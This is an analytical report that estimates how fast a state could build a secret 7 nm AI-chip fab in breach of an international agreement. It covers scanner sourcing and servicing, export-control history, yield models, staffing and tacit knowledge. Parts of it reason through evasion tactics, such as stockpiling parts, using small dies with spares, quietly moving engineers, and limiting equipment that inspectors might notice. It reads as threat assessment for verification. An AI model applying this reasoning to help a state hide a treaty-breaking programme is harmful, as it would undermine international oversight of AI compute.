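After chipmaking machines are delivered, engineers must continually recalibrate them, replace worn parts and update their software. DUV scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the AEI report, and ASML often does this at the customer's fab. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at some sites.

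China's advanced fabs might not run for long without this support. Patel and colleagues thought that a complete American cut-off would leave them "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". ChinaTalk cites experts who expect the machines to fail within a year, but doubts that the fabs would simply stop. Most of the service engineers are Chinese, and fabs could hire them directly if the foreign companies left. Replacement parts would be the bigger problem. The lasers in ASML's DUV scanners, for instance, wear out and usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes.

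China's experience supports the longer estimates, at least for machines other than scanners. US rules already bar American toolmakers from servicing China's advanced fabs, yet those fabs still make 7 nm chips. The House Select Committee cites Financial Times reporting that some have improved their old ASML scanners with second-hand parts and outside engineers. But ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service machines in those fabs, so this doesn't show what would happen under a full cut-off. According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's scanners could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

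Over three years, a secret fab's two scanners would need about 12 rounds of maintenance. The owner could prepare for the cut-off by stockpiling parts, or by buying a third scanner to use for spares. The third scanner would cost nearly $90 million, the price Bloomberg gives for an immersion scanner, which would add about 1% to the $8 billion estimated earlier for the whole 7 nm project without secrecy. However, some parts deteriorate in storage, and TrendForce notes that outside engineers may struggle to replace a maker's proprietary software. A scanner might last six to twelve months without preparation, and probably several years with a good stock of parts and experienced engineers.

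### Did export controls slow China?

Export controls on China are the closest existing test of how well an agreement could keep chipmaking machines from a state. They have worked best on EUV machines. The Netherlands has blocked exports of these machines to China since 2019, ASML says it has never sold one there, and the House Select Committee finds that China still can't make 5 nm chips at scale. Three people told Reuters that the wider controls had slowed China's drive for self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. SMIC's 7 nm process reached volume production in 2023, five years after TSMC's, but China was already behind before the controls began.

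Export controls did little to keep China from buying DUV scanners. The United States introduced broad restrictions in October 2022, but according to the AEI report, the Netherlands didn't extend its controls to more scanners and measurement tools until September 2024. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, and its spending with the main foreign toolmakers reached $38 billion that year. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to these stockpiled scanners rather than to domestic ones.

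New fabs can still buy tools before export controls cover them. The House Select Committee reports that Huali, a Shanghai chipmaker, was preparing a 7 nm line while it was not on any American blacklist, and might have all its tools before governments agreed to restrict it. Chinese chipmakers' profits rose 2,850% in the first half of 2026, which Semafor treats as a sign that China is overcoming the controls. This is weak evidence, because a worldwide memory shortage has raised prices.

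China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Tighter rules may explain part of the fall, but Chinese buyers may also have already stockpiled the machines they needed. Export controls succeeded when they covered all of China before it had any of the machines they restricted, but did much less when buyers had two years' warning. Negotiating a treaty in public would give buyers the same warning.

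### How much time does each source add?

The table compares each source with a three-year project in which the machines must arrive by month 18. The figures for home-made scanners are for China, starting from its position in late 2026.

| Source of machines | Effect on the three-year estimate |
|---|---|
| Bought before the agreement | No delay; may save up to a year if the building is ready |
| Moved from declared fabs | No delay if the moves happen during construction; otherwise 3–6 months |
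| Second-hand or through other companies | 0–12 months or more; some machines may never turn up |
| Home-made DUV scanners | About 6 months to 4 years |
| Home-made EUV scanners | About 4 to 10 years |

A state with no lithography industry would be much worse off. The global industry took about 30 years to get from its first DUV research machine to commercial 7 nm production, so even copying a known design might take more than a decade.

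A real project would mix these sources. China could use ASML scanners it already has and buy most of its etching, deposition and cleaning machines from domestic companies. Even then, its secret 7 nm fab would take about three years to build. A state without spare scanners would probably have to find them abroad, and might need four years or more.

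## How long before a new fab makes enough working chips?

A secret 7 nm fab that starts 2,000 wafers a month could have made 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) by about 16 months after its first finished wafers, if its engineers copy a process they already run. If they have to develop the process themselves, reaching that total would probably take two and a half to three and a half years. Most of the difference comes from yield, the share of dies that work.

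### Defects and yield

A speck of dust or a badly etched line can ruin a die if it falls in the wrong place. Engineers count these fatal faults per square centimetre of wafer and call the result the defect density, *D*. If defects fall at random, a die of area *A* has *AD* of them on average. The die works only if it has none, which gives the Poisson yield model:

Y = e<sup>−AD</sup>

An H100's processor die has an area of 8.14 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², roughly what a leading chipmaker achieves on a mature process, 44% of these dies work. Fewer than 2% work at 0.5 defects per cm², so five times as many defects cut the output of working dies by a factor of about 26.

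The Poisson model is too pessimistic for a bad process, because real defects tend to cluster. Several defects on the same die spoil only that die. A university lecture, UMBC's *Design Verification & Testing*, illustrates this with a wafer of 22 dies, where scattered defects leave 12 good dies and clustered ones leave 17. The American chip industry's 1997 roadmap adopted a formula that allows for clustering, according to Semiconductor Digest:

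Y = (1 + AD/α)<sup>−α</sup>

The cluster factor, α, is smaller when defects cluster more. If α is 2, the H100 die has a yield of 51% at 0.1 defects per cm² and 11% at 0.5. Clustering makes little difference at the lower defect density, but at the higher one the yield is six times what the Poisson model predicts.

Both formulas leave out some losses. They cover only the dies on finished wafers, and some wafers break or get scrapped on the way. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one wafer in 10,000, about 90% of wafers would survive. Wafers can also have parametric errors, which occur when a step misses its physical tolerances, for example by leaving a film too thick. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing*, note that these errors are more serious in new processes, because engineers don't yet understand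 those processes well. Such an error can affect every die on a wafer, so even a perfectly clean fab may produce no working chips for months.

### Making use of faulty silicon

AI processors consist largely of identical computing blocks, so designers can include spares. The H100's die has 144 blocks, and the main version of the chip uses 132. Nvidia can therefore switch off up to 12 faulty blocks without losing advertised performance.

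Suppose the blocks cover 60% of the die and a defect anywhere else ruins the chip. At 0.5 defects per cm², the average die has two or three faulty blocks, so 12 spares are almost always enough. The yield then depends only on the other 40% of the area, and rises from 1.7% without spares to 20%. More spares would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining losses come from parts of the die that have no duplicate.

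The designer could also split the processor into four dies of about 2 cm² each. At the same defect density, 36% of these dies would work. This helps only if the packaging plant tests the dies before joining them. If it joined four untested dies, all four would work less than 2% of the time, which is no better than the large die.

| Defects per cm² | Large die | Large die, clustered defects | Large die with spare blocks | Quarter-size dies |
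|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 67% | 69% | 85% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 51% | 72% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 30% | 52% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0.03% | 4% | 4% | 13% |

*Share of dies that work. Every column except the third uses the Poisson model.*

With both spare blocks and quarter-size dies, 67% of the dies would work even at 0.5 defects per cm². A state with a poor process would therefore do better with small dies and plenty of spare blocks than with a copy of Nvidia's design.

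### How engineers raise yield

Better design only limits the damage, and the fab still has to reduce its defects. Engineers do this by repeating a cycle:

1. The fab processes a batch of wafers and tests the dies.
2. Engineers look for patterns in the failures, examine some of the bad dies under a microscope and trace the fault to a machine or step.
3. They change something, such as a temperature, a chemical or a cleaning schedule.
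4. The fab sends new wafers through the changed process, and the engineers compare the results.

A wafer takes two or three months to pass through an advanced fab, so the last step is slow. Mike Hillis suggested in the newsletter of FabTime, which sells software to fabs, that fabs with shorter cycle times have better yields mainly because their engineers get more "cycles of learning". Engineers can test a few steps separately in days, but they need complete wafers to find faults caused by interactions between steps. Appleyard and colleagues found that even familiar steps often behave unexpectedly when a fab combines them with new ones.

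A simple formula shows how much the cycle time matters. If each learning cycle takes *T* months and removes a fraction *f* of the remaining defects, the defect density after *t* months is:

D(t) = D<sub>0</sub>(1 − f)<sup>t/T</sup>

Reducing the defect density from 1 to 0.2 per cm² would raise the yield of a 4 cm² die, about the size of the one in Huawei's Ascend 950, from 2% to 45%. If each cycle removes a quarter of the remaining defects, this would take between five and six cycles. A commercial fab that completes a cycle in two and a half months would need 14 months. A secret fab that needs four months per cycle, because it has less equipment for analysis and no help from toolmakers, would need 22 months.

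A small fab would probably also remove fewer defects in each cycle, because it has fewer wafers for experiments. Suppose a process change would raise the yield of an H100-size die from 10% to 12%. Engineers would need about 3,800 dies from each version of the process, or 120 wafers in total, to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If a fifth of wafer starts went to experiments, a fab with 2,000 starts a month could make three such comparisons a month, and a fab with 50,000 could make about 80. If the small fab removed only 15% of its defects in each four-month cycle, it would need 40 months to reach the 45% yield.

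Random variation between wafers makes the problem worse. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) estimated this variation from detailed yield data at five plants and simulated the same experiment in each. The variation was high in all but the best plants, so engineers at the other plants were more likely to draw the wrong conclusion from a test. A new fab with unfamiliar machines would presumably have high variation too.

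### What studies of learning have found

Economists usually measure learning by cumulative output rather than by time. They assume that the cost of a chip, *c*, falls as a producer's experience, *H*, grows:

c = c<sub>1</sub>H<sup>γ</sup>

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> is the initial cost and γ is a negative number. Each doubling of experience cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2<sup>γ</sup>, which economists call the learning rate. In chipmaking, much of the fall in cost comes from better yield.

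The classic study, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), used quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM memory chips. It had no data on the firms' costs, so it inferred them from prices and market shares. Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled. A firm learned roughly three times as much from making another chip itself as from a competitor making one, whether or not the competitor was in the same country.

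Irwin and Klenow also report that as much as 90% of output may be faulty early in a chip's life, compared with under 10% later. They cite an estimate that American and Japanese firms both began making one kind of memory chip in 1978 with yields of about 2%, and that four years later yields had reached 26% in the United States and 39% in Japan. The estimate comes from a model fitted to market data, and today's fabs have much better instruments for finding faults, so it is a weak guide to a modern fab.

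Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied a more recent period and the kind of chip that matters here. They had 17,089 survey responses from companies that bought non-memory wafers between 2004 and 2019. Like Irwin and Klenow, they had to infer costs from prices. Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on what counts as experience:

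| What counts as experience | Learning rate |
|---|---:|
| A producer's own output on the same process | 4.5% |
| Also its output on other processes | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output on the same process | 22.3% |

Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last figure, which reflects lower starting prices in countries that adopted a process late. China's 90 nm prices, for example, started lower than Taiwan's and Japan's had. They interpret this as late adopters learning from the leaders, though they can't rule out that China subsidised its early production. They estimate that a producer learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of foreign output. But foreign output is often more than seven times larger, so a producer may learn more from it in total.

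The two studies differ on how much experience carries over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven memory generations, while Goldberg and colleagues found a substantial effect. The second result is more relevant to a secret AI chip fab because it concerns processors. It suggests that engineers who have worked at 14 nm would have a useful head start at 7 nm.

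If learning depended only on cumulative output, a small fab would be impractical. After a year, a fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month has processed 24,000 wafers, while one with 50,000 has processed 600,000. With a learning rate of 20%, the large fab's chips would cost about a third as much as the small fab's, and the small fab would need 25 years to process as many wafers.

The small secret fab can do much better if it learns from other fabs. Suppose the state's declared fabs have run a million wafers through the same process. If the secret fab learned from them only as well as producers learn from foreign fabs, the estimates by Goldberg and colleagues imply that its costs after a year would be about half what they would be otherwise. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated SMIC's capacity for its advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the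 end of 2025. At that rate, SMIC could process a million wafers in under two years.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) concluded that yields improve after a fab introduces a new process through deliberate engineering work, not just as a by-product of volume. An earlier version of the study, summarised by Appleyard and colleagues, found that fabs reduced defects faster when they assigned more engineers to experiments. But this took engineers away from the fabs' older processes, which then improved more slowly. A secret fab with a single process would avoid that conflict, though the declared fabs might suffer if it took their best people.

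Appleyard and colleagues also compared eight processes for the same 4-megabit memory chip. One had a yield of only about 1% in its second month, judging by its costs, but by the eleventh month it had the best yield in the sample. This recovery was unusual, because fabs in their wider sample that started with many defects had difficulty catching up, especially on the newest processes. All of these fabs belonged to established companies. A new organisation probably wouldn't start with such a low yield, but if it did, it would be very unlikely to recover as quickly.

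### Copying a working process

The fastest way to get a good yield is to copy a process that already has one. Under Intel's Copy Exactly method, engineers develop a process in one fab, then reproduce its machines, settings and materials as closely as they can in every other fab that will use it. They copy everything because nobody fully understands which details matter. This also leaves them fewer differences to check if the new fab's yield is lower.

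Hatch and Mowery found that fabs introduced new processes more successfully when they had the same equipment as the development site and were close to it. Some knowledge is specific to the site where engineers developed the process, so a transfer always loses part of it. In the 1980s IBM reduced this loss by having its plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compare the causes of bad memory chips. IBM's engineers, quoted by Irwin and Klenow, said yields rose at both plants.

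TSMC's first fab in Arizona shows what an experienced company can achieve. In October 2024, shortly before volume production began, the head of TSMC's American business said the fab's yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. This is the company's own figure, and it gives only the difference, not the yield itself. Still, the fab seems to have needed almost no extra time to catch up. Goldberg (2024) noted that sceptics had expected the project to fail because chipmaking depends so heavily on accumulated experience. The fab's delays came earlier, during construction and tool installation.

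A secret fab could copy only part of what TSMC did. Its machines might be a mix of stored, second-hand and domestic models, and each one that differed from the original fab's would need new settings. It couldn't openly exchange data with the declared fabs. It would also need some of the engineers who had run the original process, because written instructions rarely record the experiments that failed. A state could copy the process more exactly if it moved a full set of machines out of a declared fab, but inspectors would be more likely to notice.

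The Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong may soon provide a better test. The government has directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to the Hua Hong group, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). These processes are harder to run than TSMC's, and Hua Hong will have to reproduce them with help from SMIC but less from foreign toolmakers. If it quickly reaches SMIC's yields, a secret fab with SMIC's support probably could too.

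### SMIC's yields at 7 nm and beyond

SMIC is the main example of a company developing an advanced process without EUV machines. It has introduced three generations of 7 nm technology, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+2 reached the market in a Huawei phone in late 2023. Two years later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues still called SMIC's 7 nm yields "poor". They blamed export controls, the immature process and the large size of Huawei's AI dies.

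Nobody outside the companies knows the actual yields. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield on its newest AI chips had risen to almost 40%, from 20% a year earlier. Chris McGuire, a former US official, assumed lower yields later that year in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. McGuire first made the generous assumption of 30% for fabrication and 75% for packaging, so that 23% of dies would end up in working chips. A second calculation used 10% and 50%, or 5% overall, which McGuire thought was low but could be right.

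A moderate disagreement about the defect density of SMIC's process is enough to explain the gap between these estimates. In the Poisson model, a 665 mm² die like the Ascend 910C's has a fabrication yield of 40% at 0.14 defects per cm² and 10% at 0.35, so a defect density 2.5 times as high cuts the output of working dies to a quarter. Production figures don't show which yield is right. The US Commerce Department said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated 805,000, but their figure includes dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC.

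SMIC's newest process, N+3, is used in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner took the chip apart in June 2026 and found that it has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. TechInsights also analysed the chip and found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 remains well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although some reports describe it as close to 5 nm.

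SMIC achieves this density by printing its finest wires with quadruple patterning, where TSMC needs only double patterning. Quadruple patterning requires more masks, more steps and more precise alignment between layers. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 doesn't match N6 in maturity or cost. A TechInsights analyst expected "significant yield challenges", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre AI chips because their yields would be too low.

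SMIC can still sell phone chips made this way, because they are much smaller. The Kirin 9030 is about 140 mm². At 0.5 defects per cm², half of these dies would work, compared with 14% of 400 mm² dies and under 4% of 665 mm² dies. A phone on sale is therefore evidence that a process works, but not that it can make large AI chips in quantity.

TechInsights is probably right that large dies would be a poor commercial use of N+3, but a state could instead build each AI chip from several phone-size dies. For a secret fab, N+2 still looks like the better choice, because SMIC has several years of experience with it and fewer of its layers need the most difficult patterning.

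### What a state gains by accepting poor yield

A state that doesn't need to make a profit can start production long before a company would. The secret 7 nm fab would cost about $500 million a year to run, or $21,000 per wafer. If every die worked, a wafer of chips like the Ascend 950 would supply about 36 H100e. At a yield of 5%, it would supply 1.8 H100e, at a running cost of about $12,000 each. Even at 2%, the running cost would be about $29,000 per H100e, close to the price of an H100 in 2025. These figures exclude memory, packaging and the cost of building the fab. But once the fab is paid for, the state has little reason to leave it idle while yields improve.

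The table shows how output might grow in three cases. All three assume 2,000 wafer starts a month, a 4 cm² die, a four-month learning cycle, the Poisson model, and that memory and packaging keep up. Time starts at the first finished wafers.

| Case | Starting yield | Defects removed per cycle | Time to 100,000 H100e | Time to 500,000 H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copied process | 30% | 25% | 5 months | 16 months |
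| New process | 2% | 25% | 16 months | 30 months |
| New process, slow learning | 2% | 15% | 21 months | 40 months |

The starting yields and rates of improvement are guesses, though 30% is similar to public estimates for SMIC. Clustered defects or spare blocks would raise yields considerably in the early months. With a cluster factor of 2, for example, a new process would start at a yield of 11% rather than 2%. Parametric errors could delay everything by keeping the yield at zero, and experiments would use up some wafers.

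In the second case, yield takes 22 months to reach 45%. By then, a state that started production at once would have about 240,000 H100e, while one that waited for that yield would have none. Accepting poor yield saves about nine months for a state that wants 100,000 H100e, but only about five for one that wants 500,000, because most of the larger stock comes from the later months, when yields are better.

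The state could also make up for a low yield by building a larger fab. In the model in *Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing and process* (Weber, 2002), the speed of learning affects a company's profit more than extra capacity does, but a state can choose capacity instead. At a yield of 5%, a fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month makes as many working chips as one with 2,000 starts and a 50% yield. At commercial rates, the building and machines would cost about $5.4 billion rather than $2 billion. A state could afford that, but the fab would need about 12 scanners instead of two, and many more of everything else that inspectors might look for.

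Similarly, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues think that one of ASML's older immersion scanners, the NXT:1980, could probably print chips beyond 7 nm if somebody subsidised the low speed and yield. The state could also keep chips that a company would reject as too slow and run them at a lower speed.

Poor yield is a much bigger problem in packaging, because each failed package wastes a good processor and its memory. If only half the packages worked, 500,000 H100s would need 5 million memory stacks rather than 2.5 million. A state with a limited stockpile of memory should therefore practise packaging with dummy or rejected chips while it waits for the fab's first good processors.

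## Could a secret fab be staffed?

A secret 7 nm fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month would need about 850 permanent staff. Its owner could train most of them during the three years of construction, but around 150 would have to know from the start how to run an advanced process. China could find these people in its existing fabs, although their colleagues might notice that they had left. A country without an advanced chipmaker would have to recruit them abroad or spend many years training its own.

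### How many people does a small fab need?

TSMC's Arizona site had about 2,200 employees at the end of 2024, according to 9to5Mac, around when its first fab began volume production. TSMC planned that fab for about 20,000 wafer starts a month, so it had roughly 110 employees per thousand monthly wafer starts. At that ratio, the secret fab would need 220 people. However, a very small fab has four to five times as many machines per wafer, and most of the staff look after machines, so the estimate rises to 880 to 1,100 people. CSIS's *Reshoring Semiconductor Manufacturing* similarly puts one fab's skilled workforce at hundreds of people, and sometimes more than a thousand.

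Counting the jobs gives a slightly lower figure. A fab runs day and night, so it takes about five people to keep one post filled all week. Suppose each shift has 50 technicians (one for every four of the 200 machines), 20 people who measure wafers and keep them moving, and 14 who run the water, gas and power systems. That makes 84 posts, or about 420 people.

Equipment engineers keep the machines working. If two engineers understand each of 105 kinds of machine, and each engineer covers two kinds, the fab needs 105 equipment engineers. Another 35 could do the repairs that toolmakers' staff normally handle. The other figures in the table are guesses.

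| Role | People | Time to train a newcomer |
|---|---:|---|
| Technicians and operators | 420 | Weeks to two years |
| Equipment engineers | 140 | One to two years, longer for scanners |
| Process engineers | 100 | One to two years for routine work |
| Yield and defect specialists | 50 | Several years |
| Process integration engineers | 30 | Perhaps five to ten years |
| Managers, planners, computing and supply staff | 110 | Months |
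| **Total** | **850** | |

Engineers and specialists make up 38% of this total, close to the 39% reported for American fabs in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). The number of operators may be too high. Electronic Design's *Labor Shortage Looms Over U.S. Ambitions for American-Made Chips* reports that automation is making some production jobs obsolete.

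Memory and packaging would need their own staff. If staff numbers scale with the cost of building each line, the memory line would need about 450 people, and packaging might need 200. A state with a stockpile of HBM could do without the memory staff.

The project would also need about 2,200 builders for 18 months, if a third of the building's cost of about $400 million paid for labour at $40,000 per worker per year. TSMC's far larger Arizona site had around 8,000 workers a day, according to TweakTown's *Taiwan is king*. Most of the secret fab's builders could come from ordinary construction, but electricians and pipefitters who have worked on clean rooms are harder to find. Karsten and Koslosky link a shortage of them to delays in Arizona and Ohio.

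### Which skills take years to learn?

Technicians are the easiest to train. Colleges in Arizona run a ten-day course with Intel and TSMC that covers clean-room rules, safety and basic tools. Other American colleges offer two-year degrees. Engineers new to chipmaking typically need one to two years of extra training, according to a government survey cited by Karsten and Koslosky. A secret project could fit all this training into the construction period if the trainees had a working fab to practise in. TSMC sends engineers from Arizona to Taiwan to learn its newest processes, according to Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (2025).

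Process integration takes much longer to learn. A process engineer handles one kind of step, such as etching, while an integration engineer has to make all the steps work together. Heating a wafer to improve one layer, for example, can spread the atoms that an earlier step implanted in the silicon and spoil the transistors. Such problems may appear only when the wafer is finished, two or three months later, so an engineer who waits for each result before making the next change gets only four to six results a year. Five to ten years of experience seems a reasonable guess for whoever leads this work.

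Not every engineer needs that much experience. Will Hunt of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, estimated that American subsidies would create about 27,000 chip jobs, of which about 3,500 would need foreign workers, ideally people already employed by leading chipmakers. The same share of a staff of 850 would be about 110 people. Rapidus sent 150 engineers to the United States for training, according to TrendForce. SMIC gained about 200 experienced engineers from Samsung in 2017. These groups had different tasks, so 150 is only a rough estimate of how many experienced engineers a secret fab would need.

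### Why a written recipe isn't enough

A fab's recipe lists the settings for each step, such as temperature, gas flow and time. But two machines of the same model can give slightly different results from the same settings, and each machine changes as its parts wear. Experienced engineers learn which differences matter and what to adjust, often without being able to fully explain how they know. The chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell", according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

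Few organisations employ people who know how to make advanced chips. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, 87% of them in Taiwan, which has over 90% of the world's advanced-node capacity, according to SemiAnalysis. Most other engineers with comparable experience work for Samsung, Intel or SMIC. A state that can't hire from any of these companies has almost nobody to learn from.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such skill is slow to rebuild. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on that history and on interviews with weapons designers. According to their account in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, provided for 38 scientists and assistants because the physics seemed well understood. Less than three years later, the laboratory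 had about 3,000 technical staff, and many of the hardest problems had turned out to be practical engineering.

Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some had detailed information about the American design. They still took longer.

| Country | Help with weapon design | Years to first test |
|---|---|---:|
| United States | No earlier programme to copy | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed description from a spy | 4 |
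| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 |
| France | None known | 5 |
| China | Limited Soviet help | About 9 |

These times are weak evidence about the effect of skill alone, because each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and Britain had fewer resources than the United States. MacKenzie acknowledges this and accepts that engineers can bring relevant skills from related industries.

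One objection is that all five countries succeeded, and the first nuclear tests outside the United States apparently all worked. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory had access to American weapons data, but it chose unfamiliar designs and its first two tests failed. This suggests that a secret fab would be safer copying a familiar process than trying a better one.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) presents a stronger challenge. Kemp studied 21 national programmes to build gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp added that states still need to know how to run a research programme, and that a lack of this knowledge seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

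But the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and general engineering skills have spread widely since. TSMC only began volume production at 7 nm in 2018. A fab must also repeat hundreds of delicate steps on thousands of wafers. Kemp's finding is therefore a better guide to who might make 7 nm chips in a few decades than to who could make them now.

Dennis takes a middle position, arguing that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a programme but causes more early failures, raises costs and adds time. For a secret fab, the delay would come mainly while engineers were raising the yield, and it could reach two years on the earlier estimates.

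### How TSMC staffed its Arizona fab

TSMC had trouble finding staff in Arizona even though it already knew the process. It brought in around 500 Taiwanese workers to speed up construction. When the first fab was ready for production, about half its employees had come from Taiwan. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) found that there were far too few qualified people for the company's planned growth. TSMC was hiring most of its engineers from Arizona State University, which had created new courses for the industry.

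The reliance on Taiwanese staff has lasted well beyond construction. In May 2026 more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year postings, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). TSMC might seek to extend some of them, and it was also dealing with visa delays.

The head of Taiwan's National Development Council said that mass production at the fab had succeeded "on the first try", and the yield matched that of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. A large group of experienced engineers can evidently make up for a local workforce's inexperience.

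If a secret fab copied TSMC's ratio, about 425 of its 850 staff would come from existing fabs, rather than 150. That is probably more than it needs. The 1,100 people who moved from Taiwan were just over 1% of TSMC's workforce, so the company could easily have sent more than it needed to.

### The engineers who moved to SMIC

SMIC has depended on engineers from abroad since its beginning. Richard Chang, a Taiwanese executive, founded the company in 2000 and hired a team from TSMC, according to Verdict.

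SMIC's most important recruit was probably Liang Mong-song, a former research chief at TSMC. Liang joined Samsung in 2011 and helped it move directly from 28 nm to 14 nm. He went to SMIC in 2017 and brought 200 engineers from Samsung, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. SMIC began mass-producing 14 nm chips in late 2019. DIGITIMES credits Liang with helping to speed up five generations of development, from 28 nm to 7 nm.

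Investors also seemed to think that SMIC depended on him. Its shares fell almost 10% in December 2020 after reports that he had resigned, according to Fortune's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020). He stayed, so we don't know how well SMIC would have managed without him.

Liang's contribution is hard to separate from SMIC's other advantages. The company was already making chips and had state support and access to most foreign machines. Even with his team, SMIC took about six years to reach volume production at 7 nm, and its yields remained poor.

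Experienced engineers are not enough if a project is badly run. Two Chinese start-ups, HSMC and QXIC, hired more than 100 TSMC engineers, according to Tom's Hardware. HSMC planned an $18.4 billion fab for 14 nm chips, but it ran short of money and collapsed in 2021 without producing any.

### A state that already has advanced fabs

SMIC's engineers now have years of experience at 7 nm, so China no longer needs someone like Liang to build a 7 nm fab. To staff a secret one, it would need to move people out of fabs where others know them.

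SMIC had an estimated capacity of 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025. If it employs as many people per wafer as TSMC does in Arizona, about 5,000 people work on producing them. A secret fab that took 150 to 425 of these people would remove 3% to 9% of that workforce. The share lost would be greater among senior engineers, who have the most useful experience. Yields in the declared fabs might fall, and customers, suppliers and former colleagues could notice who had left.

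China's EUV project shows that a state can assemble a skilled team in secret, at least for several years. Besides former ASML engineers, the project has about 100 recent graduates who take apart and rebuild machine components. A camera at each desk records their work. Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and the company keeps them isolated from one another, according to Reuters.

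Isolating employees from each other's work would be harder in a fab. Integration engineers need to know what happens at every step, and yield specialists need to compare faults across the whole process. The more the owner restricts what these people can share, the longer they will take to find the causes of bad chips. Any one of the hundreds of employees could also reveal the project.

### A state that has to create its workforce

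Rapidus, which hired openly, was gaining 20 to 30 employees a month in early 2024, according to the Government of Japan (2024). At that rate, hiring 850 people would take 28 to 43 months. Japan also had an older chip industry to draw on, and Rapidus looked for people with development experience at large companies, according to Lu in *Japan's Rapidus to have 100 engineers in IBM facility by summer*.

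IBM has provided much of the training for Rapidus's engineers. Its laboratory in Albany, New York, has an experimental line where engineers look for faults that might arise in mass production. About half the Rapidus engineers there were working on production processes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Step Aside*. Even with this help, Rapidus will begin volume production in October 2027 at the earliest, five years after its founding.

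A 7 nm process would be easier, but a secret project would probably have no partner like IBM. Five years therefore looks optimistic for a country with good engineers but no advanced chipmaker. A country without any chip industry would need longer, because its managers would also have to learn how to run a fab.

Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that a secret project should not rely on purchases alone. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and measuring equipment, and obtained weapons-related software, but still had no bomb in 1991, after about 15 years. An Israeli air raid in 1981 was partly responsible, though MacKenzie also reports that a lack of skilled people held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design.

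Such a country could try to hire foreign engineers. Taiwan has lost more than 3,000 chip engineers to China, according to a Nikkei report cited by Tom's Hardware. China's recruiters offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. Paying 425 people $700,000 each would cost about $300 million, roughly 2% of the fab's total cost. The state could afford that, but it would have to persuade hundreds of people to leave well-paid jobs for a project it couldn't openly describe.

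### Could AI replace the missing engineers?

AI and faster computing can already take over some of the analysis. An Nvidia executive said in February 2026 that the company's chips speed up lithography calculations by up to 70 times and TSMC's design simulations by up to 100 times, according to DIGITIMES. Chipmakers had used this kind of computing mostly for lithography one or two years earlier, but they now also use it to detect defects, inspect wafers and simulate materials.

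This should help a small team test more ideas before it uses any wafers. But a faster calculation doesn't show that a fab can manage with fewer experienced engineers, and there seems to be no public example of AI bringing up an advanced process without them. Rapidus is working with Nvidia but still sent its engineers to IBM for training.

The earlier model of yield learning gives some idea of how much AI could help. The slowest team in that model removed 15% of its remaining defects in each four-month cycle and needed 40 months to reach a good yield. If AI helped the same team find the causes of defects faster and remove half of the remaining defects in each cycle, the team would need about nine months. AI could save an inexperienced team years, but the team would still have to wait for wafers to pass through the fab to test each fix.

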